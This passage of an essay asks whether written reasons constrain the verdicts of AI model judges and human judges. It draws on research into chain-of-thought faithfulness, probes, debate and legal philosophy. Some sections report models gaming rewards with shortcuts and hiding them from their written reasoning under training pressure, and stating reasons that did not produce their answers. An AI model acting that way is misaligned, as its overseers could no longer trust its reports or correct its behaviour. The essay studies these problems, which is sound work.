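Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models had usually formed their answers before writing. But the dots do not isolate the effect of removing the reasoning. They changed 52% of the larger Gemma model's answers about sport. When the researchers told that model to answer without reasoning, it got 78% right, so at most a quarter of the answers it got right with reasoning could have become wrong. On logic, the dots changed none of one Qwen model's 50 answers, but its overall accuracy fell from 83% to 72% when it had to answer directly. The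 prompt with the dots still included worked examples with full reasoning, which may have helped the Qwen model on logic and confused the Gemma model on sport.

### Why a predictable verdict can still change

Suppose a probe perfectly reads the answer a model would give immediately, and in 85 of 100 cases that answer matches the one the model gives after writing its reasons. Writing has then changed the other 15 answers. If it corrected 12 mistakes and made 3 right answers wrong, accuracy would rise by 9 points. The smaller Gemma model's results on sport were similar. Its probe had an AUC of 0.92, or roughly 84% of predictions right, and reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 67% to 76%. Real probes also make errors, so some of the 15 mismatches could be verdicts that the probe misread and writing never changed.

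A verdict may depend on the reasons even if a probe can predict it every time. On anachronisms, the probe for the largest Qwen model had an AUC of 1.00, but 78% of that model's answers changed when it received reasoning that pointed the other way. The outcome was easy to predict because the model's own reasoning would rarely have pointed that way. Cox and colleagues describe the answer as formed early "but held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasons could still change it. The same might be true of a judge whose first impression is nearly always confirmed, since a good draft from the other side could still change her vote even if her colleagues could usually predict it.

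It is also unclear what the probe detects. Cox and colleagues think it picks up general concepts such as "impossible" rather than a decision such as "my answer is A". In the earlier example of a model judge comparing two answers, one with a wrong date, a probe could detect that the model represents the date as wrong. It could then predict the verdict even if the error affects the verdict only once the model writes about it. The removal test counts against this explanation for the easier questions, where answers mostly stayed the same without any reasoning, but it remains possible for harder ones.

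### Reasoning models and hard questions

Cox and colleagues steered five models that write reasoning only when a prompt asks for it. They also tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe worked less well on it than on the other models for every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text because developers have trained them to make that text useful.

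Whether larger reasoning models settle on an answer before writing their reasons seems to depend on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B by using probes, by stopping the models partway and forcing an answer, and by having a monitor predict the model's answer from the reasoning so far. On easy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that mostly tests recall, the probe could predict the final answer long before the monitor could, while the model went on writing as if it were still deciding. On GPQA-Diamond, whose difficult questions need several steps, the reasoning seemed genuine.

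Stopping the model as soon as the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy stayed similar on both, though individual answers may have changed. So on MMLU, which has easier questions, up to four fifths of the text came too late to improve accuracy. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and announcements of sudden insight appeared almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the model's belief, so they were probably genuine.

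*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave the same answer with and without written reasoning mostly on questions where their initial belief was strong. If model judges behave this way, writing reasons will change few verdicts in cases the model finds clear and more in cases it finds close. Writing reasons could then fail to correct a model that is confident and wrong, which is when correction is most needed.

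Reasoning models may settle some choices even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could sometimes predict whether a model would call a tool (an outside program such as a search engine) before the model had written any reasoning. Steering changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning instead of resisting it. This effect is much larger than the one steering had on GPT-OSS 20B, possibly because deciding to use a tool is more like a habit than like working out the answer to a question.

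### When the probe reads the next word

A probe used partway through the reasoning can succeed just by detecting what the model is about to write. To write "Answer B", a model must first have activations that make "B" likely, whether or not it has settled on B. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles in which a model works through several candidates before giving a final answer. They trained two probes on activations from just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, one to identify the candidate it was about to mention and the other to identify its final answer.

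For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time and the second only 22%, barely above the 19% expected by chance. The final answer was unreadable both when the model began writing and halfway through. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the model named the answer in its conclusion, and 86% of the time one token before. Yet the model solved 99% of these puzzles. As far as this kind of probe can detect, the model had no answer until it had nearly finished writing.

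The result didn't hold when Han and colleagues tested a larger Qwen model with its reasoning switched on, using MMLU questions and a different kind of probe. In that test, they could read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the probe at once, so they don't know which made the difference. Their warning matters most for judges that compare two answers, because such a judge names both repeatedly. It matters less for the main result of Cox and colleagues, who took their readings before the reasoning began.

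### Which tasks resemble judging

Of Cox and colleagues' four tasks, the questions about social acceptability look most like judging, since the model has to measure conduct against a standard. Writing out reasons mattered least on these questions. Reasoning didn't improve accuracy, removing it changed almost nothing, and even reasoning that implied the opposite answer changed few verdicts in most of the models. One steered model approved of "telling on people" after describing it as whistleblowing. The classifier counted this as a false premise, but lawyers often redescribe conduct in this way, and a reader might find the new description persuasive.

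But these questions are only a few words long, and most people could answer them at once. The probes did worst, and reasoning helped most, on the logic puzzles, which are closer to applying a statute with several conditions. Judge Marsh's boiler case resembles both. A model might favour the tenant as soon as it read about the boiler, but still need several written steps to work out whether a text message counts as "writing" under the statute. Anachronisms, sport and MMLU mostly test whether a model remembers facts, while an appeal court gets its facts from the record. None of these researchers probed a model while it read opposing briefs.

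### Planted labels

As Liu did with the bribe, researchers can plant an irrelevant detail in a model's prompt and see whether it affects the verdict, the reasons or both. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 by giving reasoning models questions with hints about the answers. According to Cox and colleagues, the models mentioned using the hints in less than 20% of samples.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, applied the idea to model judges. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most tests, one model had written both summaries to say the same thing in different words, so neither deserved to win. The researchers then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, swapped the labels, or added an impressive but meaningless badge. In the ordinary set-up, the judge gave its verdict and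 then explained it in two to four sentences.

The explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues put the average change at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. These figures are hard to accept because their formula would give two unrelated texts a score of about 0.5, and two explanations of the same choice should score lower. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines. The explanations changed a lot whichever label the judge saw, so some of the change may be rewording that any difference in the prompt would cause.

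A second measure checked whether each explanation was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other label. Mistral-7B scored highest, at about 0.43, and three of the five judges scored 0.10 or less. But a judge whose explanations resembled each description equally often would score 0.5. Without a comparison to explanations written with no labels, these scores don't show that the labels shifted the explanations towards them.

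The labels had a clearer effect on verdicts. When the judges saw swapped labels and then the true ones, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. The ordinary judge almost never called a tie, even though the summaries were equally good, so it had no strong reason to keep its first choice. When Tapwal and colleagues made the judge write notes with quotations, lock them, and score the summaries only from the notes, it changed 5% to 22% of its verdicts. But with the labels hidden, that judge called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie, so it also had far fewer preferences to change.

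Padding one summary with redundant text gives a better test of the notes. The padding shifted the ordinary judge's verdicts towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, and those of the judge that locked its notes first by at most 2 points. The verdicts of a third judge, told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, shifted by 9 to 14 points. Naming the criteria may have given this judge more ways to praise the longer text.

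Tapwal and colleagues say that a judge that ignores irrelevant labels may still give unfaithful reasons, so passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They tested only summaries and report no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds. They also warn that their measures of explanations may depend on the scoring software.

### The shortcuts that Google's model stopped mentioning

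Training can also make a model's stated reasons differ from what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which the scoring process also had access to the model's written reasoning, so training could change what the model wrote as well as what it did. Google looked at how often the model took shortcuts to score well without doing the task properly (reward hacking), and whether it mentioned them.

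According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 of them unmentioned. If the total rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, the model would take 126 at the end and leave 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop is in words, not shortcuts, so the model may mainly have written less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

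In a comparable run where the scoring process couldn't see the reasoning, the hacking words stayed about as frequent throughout. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Google says the run was small and not part of any production model, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon itself hides shortcuts. But a developer who rewarded a model judge for reasons that looked acceptable would apply the same kind of pressure, and might get better-looking reasons for the same verdicts.

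Other training pressures can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. The models learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning described solving the problem properly. The penalty may have kept their written reasoning the same after they had stopped solving the problems that way.

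## Whether reasons can discipline a decision they did not cause

When a model takes a shortcut but describes a proper solution, its stated reasons did not produce its answer, and most developers would call that a fault. Some legal philosophers think the same gap matters much less in a judge, because an opinion has to show that the law supports the result, not how the judge came to favour it. If they are right, having to give reasons could improve verdicts even when the stated reasons did not produce them.

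### Reaching a result and justifying it

Oldfather traces this view to the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom, who noticed in 1961 that nearly all opinions read as if the judge had deduced the result from existing rules. Critics complained that judges don't decide that way, and Wasserstrom replied that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of an opinion. He separated the process of discovery, by which a judge arrives at a result, from that of justification, by which she shows that it is lawful. A judge might think of the right result while gazing at a sunset, but an opinion about the sunset would describe the discovery accurately without showing whether the result was correct.

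Martin Golding, another philosopher, compared judges with scientists. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream as he dozed by the fire. The dream explains how he got the idea but is no evidence for it. Like Rubin, Golding thought that an opinion tests a judge's result as an experiment tests a hypothesis. He considered it unfortunate if a judge didn't believe the reasons she gave, but irrelevant to whether those reasons justified the decision.

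Oldfather reviews two criticisms. First, law is often unsettled or contains conflicting lines of authority, so a judge can justify a result that she reached on improper grounds. Second, her silence about those grounds can mislead other judges. A lower-court judge may follow a higher court's published reasons exactly and still be reversed, because the higher court was influenced by something it did not state.

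The second criticism is that Wasserstrom and Golding define the decision too narrowly, as the choice of who wins. A defendant may win because he was careful, or because the plaintiff was careless too. He wins either way, but the two reasons have different consequences for everyone else. Oldfather concludes that in many cases the decision isn't complete until the judge has finished justifying it.

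Wasserstrom himself allowed for an indirect link between the two processes. Judges might adopt a way of reaching results because it produces more results they can justify. The two can also be linked within a single case. In one version of the boiler case, Judge Marsh favours the landlord because a tenant once failed to pay her. The earlier decision on text messages isn't why she wants the landlord to win, but without it she might have been unable to write an opinion for the landlord, and the tenant would have won.

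### Four ways to constrain a judge

The simplest constraint is a veto. If an opinion "won't write", the judge gives the result up, whatever made her want it.

A judge who expects colleagues, lawyers or a higher court to read her reasons may rule out a result before she votes for it. Oldfather mentions "woodshed avoidance", roughly a trial judge's wish not to be told off by the court above, as one factor in whether trial judges write opinions. The accountability research suggests that this effect should be strongest before a judge has committed herself, so it will not show up in counts of changed votes.

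The effect also depends on which readers the judge has in mind. Mathilde Cohen, a law professor who studied a French administrative court, doubts that giving reasons reliably achieves any particular aim. She argues that how much reasons empower the people who receive them depends on how judges see the task, which depends on the court's social setting. A judge who writes to protect herself from professional criticism may never answer the losing party's main point.

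Reasons can also commit a judge in later cases. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made this argument in *Giving Reasons* (1995) and returned to it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A reason is nearly always more general than the result it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever it is. When a court gives a reason, people rely on it, so Schauer compares giving reasons with making a promise. The court can break the commitment if it has good enough grounds, but it then has to explain why.

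Suppose Marsh rules for the landlord because a text message is not "writing". A month later, another landlord texts his tenant about a rent increase, though the lease requires written notice. By Marsh's own reasoning, the tenant should win. If she wants landlords to win every time, she has to find a difference between the cases or break her commitment. A veto would not catch her leaning if she could write a respectable opinion in each case, but her earlier reasons make it harder for her to keep favouring landlords.

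Courts don't always keep such commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred people from buying homes because of their race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's action when the state enforces it. Schauer explains that the Court was unwilling to apply that reason to every racially restrictive will or contract. A judge can also leave herself more freedom in later cases by giving a narrower reason.

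*On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* argues that precedent only rarely constrains the Supreme Court. One exception is Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented when the Court struck down a ban on contraceptives in 1965 but accepted that decision as a precedent in *Roe v. Wade*. Krotoszynski (2022) finds that the constraint is stronger in some doctrines than in others. Federal judges faithfully apply the rule against prior restraint, which protects the press from orders forbidding publication. But the justices often ignore their own stated rules on when to follow constitutional precedents. Published reasons probably constrain lower courts more, because they can't overrule the courts above them.

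Finally, writing reasons gives a judge more time to think. In Liu's experiments, a forced pause reduced bias about as much as writing did, so the content of the reasons may matter little.

### How often a veto has to be right

A veto can spoil a right verdict as well as correct a wrong one. Let *e* be the share of first verdicts that are wrong. Suppose drafting reverses a share *a* of the wrong verdicts and a share *b* of the right ones. If each case has only two possible results, the new error rate is

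*e*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*)*b*

The first term counts the wrong verdicts that drafting fails to correct, and the second counts the right ones that drafting makes wrong. Drafting reduces errors only if *ea* is greater than (1 − *e*)*b*.

In 1,000 cases with *e* = 0.2, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05, drafting corrects 60 of the 200 wrong verdicts and makes 40 of the 800 right ones wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 18%. If *b* is 0.1, drafting makes 80 right verdicts wrong, and the error rate rises from 20% to 22%. This fairly small increase in *b* makes drafting harmful because there are four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

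The condition is equivalent to *e* > *b*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05, drafting helps only if more than about 14% of first verdicts are wrong. A court that starts with 5% of its verdicts wrong would end up with about 8% wrong. If a judge abandons right and wrong verdicts equally often, drafting helps only when most first verdicts are wrong. Struggling to write an opinion is therefore useful only if wrong results are considerably harder to write than right ones.

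This helps to explain why GPT-4 did worse after reviewing its own answers to school maths questions. It got 95.5% right at first, so the review had to reverse wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate of right ones to break even. For claims with conflicting evidence, Xu's test of listing evidence on both sides also gives rough values for *a* and *b*. GPT-5.6 Terra improved because it corrected 55% of its mistakes and spoiled about 7% of its right verdicts. Mistral Small 4 got worse, correcting 44% and spoiling about 16%. Some of those changes would have happened on any second run.

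Nobody has comparable figures for human judges, partly because people disagree about which verdicts were wrong. For example, lawyers disagree about whether Justice Kennedy corrected a mistake or made a new one when he changed his mind in the graduation prayer case.

Rubin's judge switched only after a second draft, for the other side, had met his standards, which makes a veto safer. Suppose 20% of first verdicts are wrong, and first drafts fail for a third of wrong verdicts and a tenth of right ones. A judge who switched after every failure would raise the error rate to about 21%. Now suppose she switches only if she can also write an acceptable opinion for the other side, which she manages 90% of the time when that side is right and 50% when it is wrong. She would then reverse 30% of wrong verdicts (*a* = 0.3) and 5% of right ones (*b* = 0.05), and the error rate would fall to 18%.

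All of this assumes that some results can't be justified in an acceptable opinion. If a judge can write one for any result, *a* and *b* are close to zero and the error rate stays the same.

### Laws that point both ways

Legal realists thought judges could usually justify either outcome, at least in cases that reach an appeal court. Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, supported this claim in 1950 by pairing rules for interpreting statutes with rules that point the other way. For example, under one rule a judge ignores legislative history if the statute's words are clear, but under another she doesn't apply even clear words literally if the result would differ from what the legislature intended.

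A judge may also be too easily satisfied by her own reasons. An Israeli Supreme Court judge can grant a rehearing if the original ruling conflicts with a precedent or is important, difficult or novel. *Why Do Judges Grant Rehearing Requests* argues that these criteria are so loose that a judge can easily persuade herself she is following the law. It cites research by Givati and Rosenberg showing that judges who disliked a ruling on political grounds were more likely to grant a rehearing.

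But Llewellyn limited his claim to cases worth fighting over. As Schauer points out, many Americans would like to pay their taxes after April 15, yet hardly anyone goes to court to argue that "April 15" means a later date. Judges are rarely asked for the results that are hardest to justify. Llewellyn thought that even in hard appeals, only some outcomes were defensible. Schauer also reports that legal factors explain considerably more of the lower courts' decisions than of the Supreme Court's. The Supreme Court chooses about 70 cases a year from more than 9,000 requests, and many of the chosen cases have good arguments on both sides. A veto should therefore have more effect in the lower courts, though they decide many cases without a full opinion.

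Legal training may narrow the range of results that judges find acceptable. *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'* compared 253 sitting judges with 800 members of the public. Both groups were culturally divided over issues such as climate change and marijuana. When they interpreted statutes, the public's answers followed those divisions but the judges' did not. Judges with opposed politics evidently agreed on which readings the law would support.

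Courts can also restrict the arguments judges may use. Bar-Ilan University's summary of Ori Katz's research reports that telling judges to follow the plain meaning of a text significantly reduced the influence of sympathy for a party. A stricter method should prevent judges from justifying some biased results that they could otherwise defend. But it could also block a fair result when the literal meaning produces an outcome the legislature never intended.

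### How judges defended biased verdicts

The best evidence against the veto comes from experiments that Liu and Li published in 2019. They first confirmed that an improper influence could affect the decisions of working Chinese judges. In one case, about a delayed move-in date, some judges read that a party had poor moral character. Liu and Li then examined how the judges justified the biased verdicts.

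The judges interpreted legal standards and concepts strategically, and adjusted their view of whether a particular law applied. They found or denied that one event had caused another, or that someone could have foreseen the harm. They also drew different conclusions from the facts. A judge could therefore call the same damage foreseeable or unforeseeable depending on whether he liked the defendant, and either finding might pass as ordinary legal judgment. Liu and Li conclude that detailed reasons do not guarantee that judges are transparent or trustworthy.

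Their results show that judges can reach a biased verdict even when they have to justify it. The results don't measure how many biased verdicts judges gave up because no technique would justify them, since those judges would appear unbiased in the data. Measuring this would require a comparison with judges who decided the same cases without giving reasons.

The techniques also differ in how much they constrain the judge later. If Marsh stretches the legal meaning of "writing", lawyers can quote her definition in the next case, whereas a finding that this tenant never sent the message affects nobody else. Appeal courts also tend to defer to a trial judge's findings of fact. A trial judge who wants a biased result therefore has good reason to reach it through findings of fact rather than through her reading of the law.

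### Insincere reasons and the losing party

Requiring reasons can also encourage judges to write things they don't believe. In *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons* (2015), Cohen argues that giving reasons can conflict with other values, including sincerity. If a judge can't admit her real reason in an opinion, she can either change the verdict or invent a better reason. The requirement constrains her decision only if she changes the verdict.

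Some insincerity is meant to control other people. *Insincere Rules* points out that courts rely on officials to enforce their decisions and can't review everything lower courts do. A higher court may therefore state a rule it doesn't want anyone to follow exactly. For example, a court that expects the police to follow rules loosely might announce a stricter rule on searches than it favours. Its stated reasons could then discipline the police even though the court doesn't believe them.

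In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), Micah Schwartzman argues that judges have a duty to give sincere public justifications. A court can use the state's power against the losing party, so the judge owes that party a justification it could in principle understand and accept. A judge who offers reasons she doesn't believe fails in this duty, even if the verdict is correct.

Schwartzman distinguishes sincerity from candour, which can require more. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* describes two versions of candour in the work of the law professor David Shapiro. In the narrow version, a judge must not knowingly write anything false or misleading. In the broader one, she must also disclose weak points in her argument and psychological influences that may have affected it.

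In the boiler case, if Marsh has forgotten the tenant who didn't pay her and believes the earlier decision settles the matter, her opinion is sincere, though it leaves out what moved her. If she remembers the tenant but still believes the earlier decision settles the matter, she is sincere but falls short of the broader kind of candour. If she thinks the earlier decision doesn't apply and relies on it anyway, she is deceiving the parties.

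The tenant has a complaint in all three situations, though it is strongest in the last. On appeal, she can challenge the reasoning about text messages, but she can't answer a grudge she doesn't know about or ask for another judge because of it. That is true even if the landlord should have won. A lower error rate is good for litigants in general, but it doesn't give this tenant a chance to argue against what decided her case.

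Schwartzman also lists reasons that pragmatists give for sacrificing candour: to win colleagues' votes, preserve good relations, keep legal doctrine clear or protect the court's standing. Other writers argue that a judge who relies on extralegal considerations should leave them out of her opinion, because admitting them could make other judges think the practice is normal. Yet giving reasons disciplines judges better when they are sincere, because a judge who has to believe her reasons can justify far fewer results than a skilled writer who only needs reasons that others will accept. Sincerity does not help, though, if the judge is unaware of her own bias.

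### Whether a model can refuse a side

Drafting reasons could act as a veto on a model's verdict only if the model stopped when it couldn't justify the result. Researchers often assign models a side to argue, usually on the assumption that the models will find something to say. In Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis's *Bias in the Mirror* (2024), two copies of a model argue opposite views and try to persuade a neutral third copy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) uses a set-up called consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. This set-up wouldn't work if the adviser refused to defend false claims.

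Models argue somewhat differently for positions they hold. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* measured models' views on subjective questions, then let them choose a side to defend before a simulated judge who leaned against those views. The models tended to choose the judge's side. They were more persuasive when defending their own views, but their arguments against those views were rated higher in quality in direct comparisons. A reader grading the arguments would therefore have had little sign that a model was defending a view it rejected.

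*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes a system in which a model can decline to argue. One model makes an initial judgment on a criminal case, and another reviews that judgment in the role of defence lawyer. At one stage, the lawyer looks for grounds such as self-defence or necessity, and it can answer "No Objection" if there clearly are none. This resembles the second draft in Rubin's story, since the first judgment faces a challenge only if the model can write something for the other side. But refusal is unlikely in close cases, because the prompt instructs the lawyer to argue for justification even when the law is ambiguous.

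Adding defence lawyers reduced the system's bias towards guilty verdicts, but this could mean fewer wrongful convictions or more wrongful acquittals. To estimate *a* and *b*, researchers could take cases with known answers, assign the model a side at random, and let it decline that side. If the system reversed the verdict after every refusal, the share of wrong sides the model declined would approximate *a*, and the share of right sides it declined would approximate *b*.

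A model that can invent law will rarely find a verdict it can't justify. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models tended to cite provisions that were irrelevant or didn't exist. To reduce this, the researchers had the model draft its justification using only provisions and facts it had already extracted. This restriction could allow the drafting step to veto a verdict, because a model that finds no suitable provision has nothing to cite.

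The model also has to recognise a bad argument when it writes one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models competing legal arguments and suggests that a model which can't evaluate arguments will find both sides equally convincing. In the veto model, *a* and *b* would be about equal for such a model, so drafting would usually do harm.

Defending a side could also change what the model believes. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) includes discussions in which one model tries to change another's opinion on a moral problem, using either information or appeals to values. It found that long exchanges can shift models' stated beliefs. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested whether models are better at persuading models from their own family. In most conditions, Claude Opus changed the verdicts of its own family 15 to 57 percentage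 points more often than those of other models. GPT-5.4 had a smaller and less consistent advantage, and in one test it was 19 points worse at persuading itself. Neither experiment had a model write an opinion alone and then vote again, but both suggest that a drafting model might persuade itself of the verdict it was told to defend.

### Who reviews a model's reasons

A model judge has no reputation at stake, and no higher court reviews its decisions. Developers can have people or other models check its reasons, but a good explanation may make a reviewer less critical. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 model judges on answers with and without explanations. On average, a plausible explanation lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 percentage points. Explanations written to persuade did not lower it more than plain ones.

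Plausible explanations sometimes changed the minds of even confident reviewers. When judges had seen an answer without an explanation and called it "definitely incorrect", they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% of the time with an empty explanation that gave no support for the answer. A reviewer might therefore do better to reach its own verdict before reading the reasons.

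How well a review works also depends on what the reviewer is asked to check. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, model reviewers asked whether explanations of denied requests were correct said yes to nearly all of them. Some did much better when asked whether following the explanation would get the request approved. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 on that question and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.67. For a legal opinion, the equivalent might be asking whether the cited case exists, what it held, and whether the result would change without it.

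Overall impressions of quality are less useful. Posner and Saran thought the rationales from judges, students and GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal were roughly similar in clarity and sophistication, even though the general's character had influenced only the judges. Two opposing advocates may reveal more than a single fluent explanation. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consulting a single adviser.

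Review during training could have an effect more like anticipation, because a model rewarded for acceptable reasons may learn to avoid verdicts it can't support. It may also learn to hide its real grounds, as Google's model did when training accidentally put pressure on its written reasoning.

### Whether earlier reasons bind a model

A human judge can remember last month's opinion, and lawyers will remind her if she forgets. A model judge normally starts each case with only its training and the current prompt. If it decides on Monday that a text message isn't "writing", that ruling won't affect its verdict on Tuesday unless someone adds the ruling to the prompt.

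Giving a model its earlier reasons can help constrain its later decisions. The fixed criteria that made model judges more consistent in the SAGE tests were a limited form of the commitment Schauer describes, since each judge stated a general standard before the comparisons showed which answers that standard would favour. A developer could go further by storing a model's rulings and retrieving the relevant ones for each new case.

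The model might still ignore its earlier reasons or invent distinctions, as human courts do. Researchers could test this with pairs of cases. In the first, the model rules on a tenant's text message about a boiler. In the second, a landlord's text about rent raises the same legal question, but following the first ruling would now favour the other party. Some runs would include the model's first opinion, some only its verdict, and some neither. If the full opinion changed the second verdict more often than the first verdict alone did, the reasons would be constraining the model, whether or not they had caused the first verdict.
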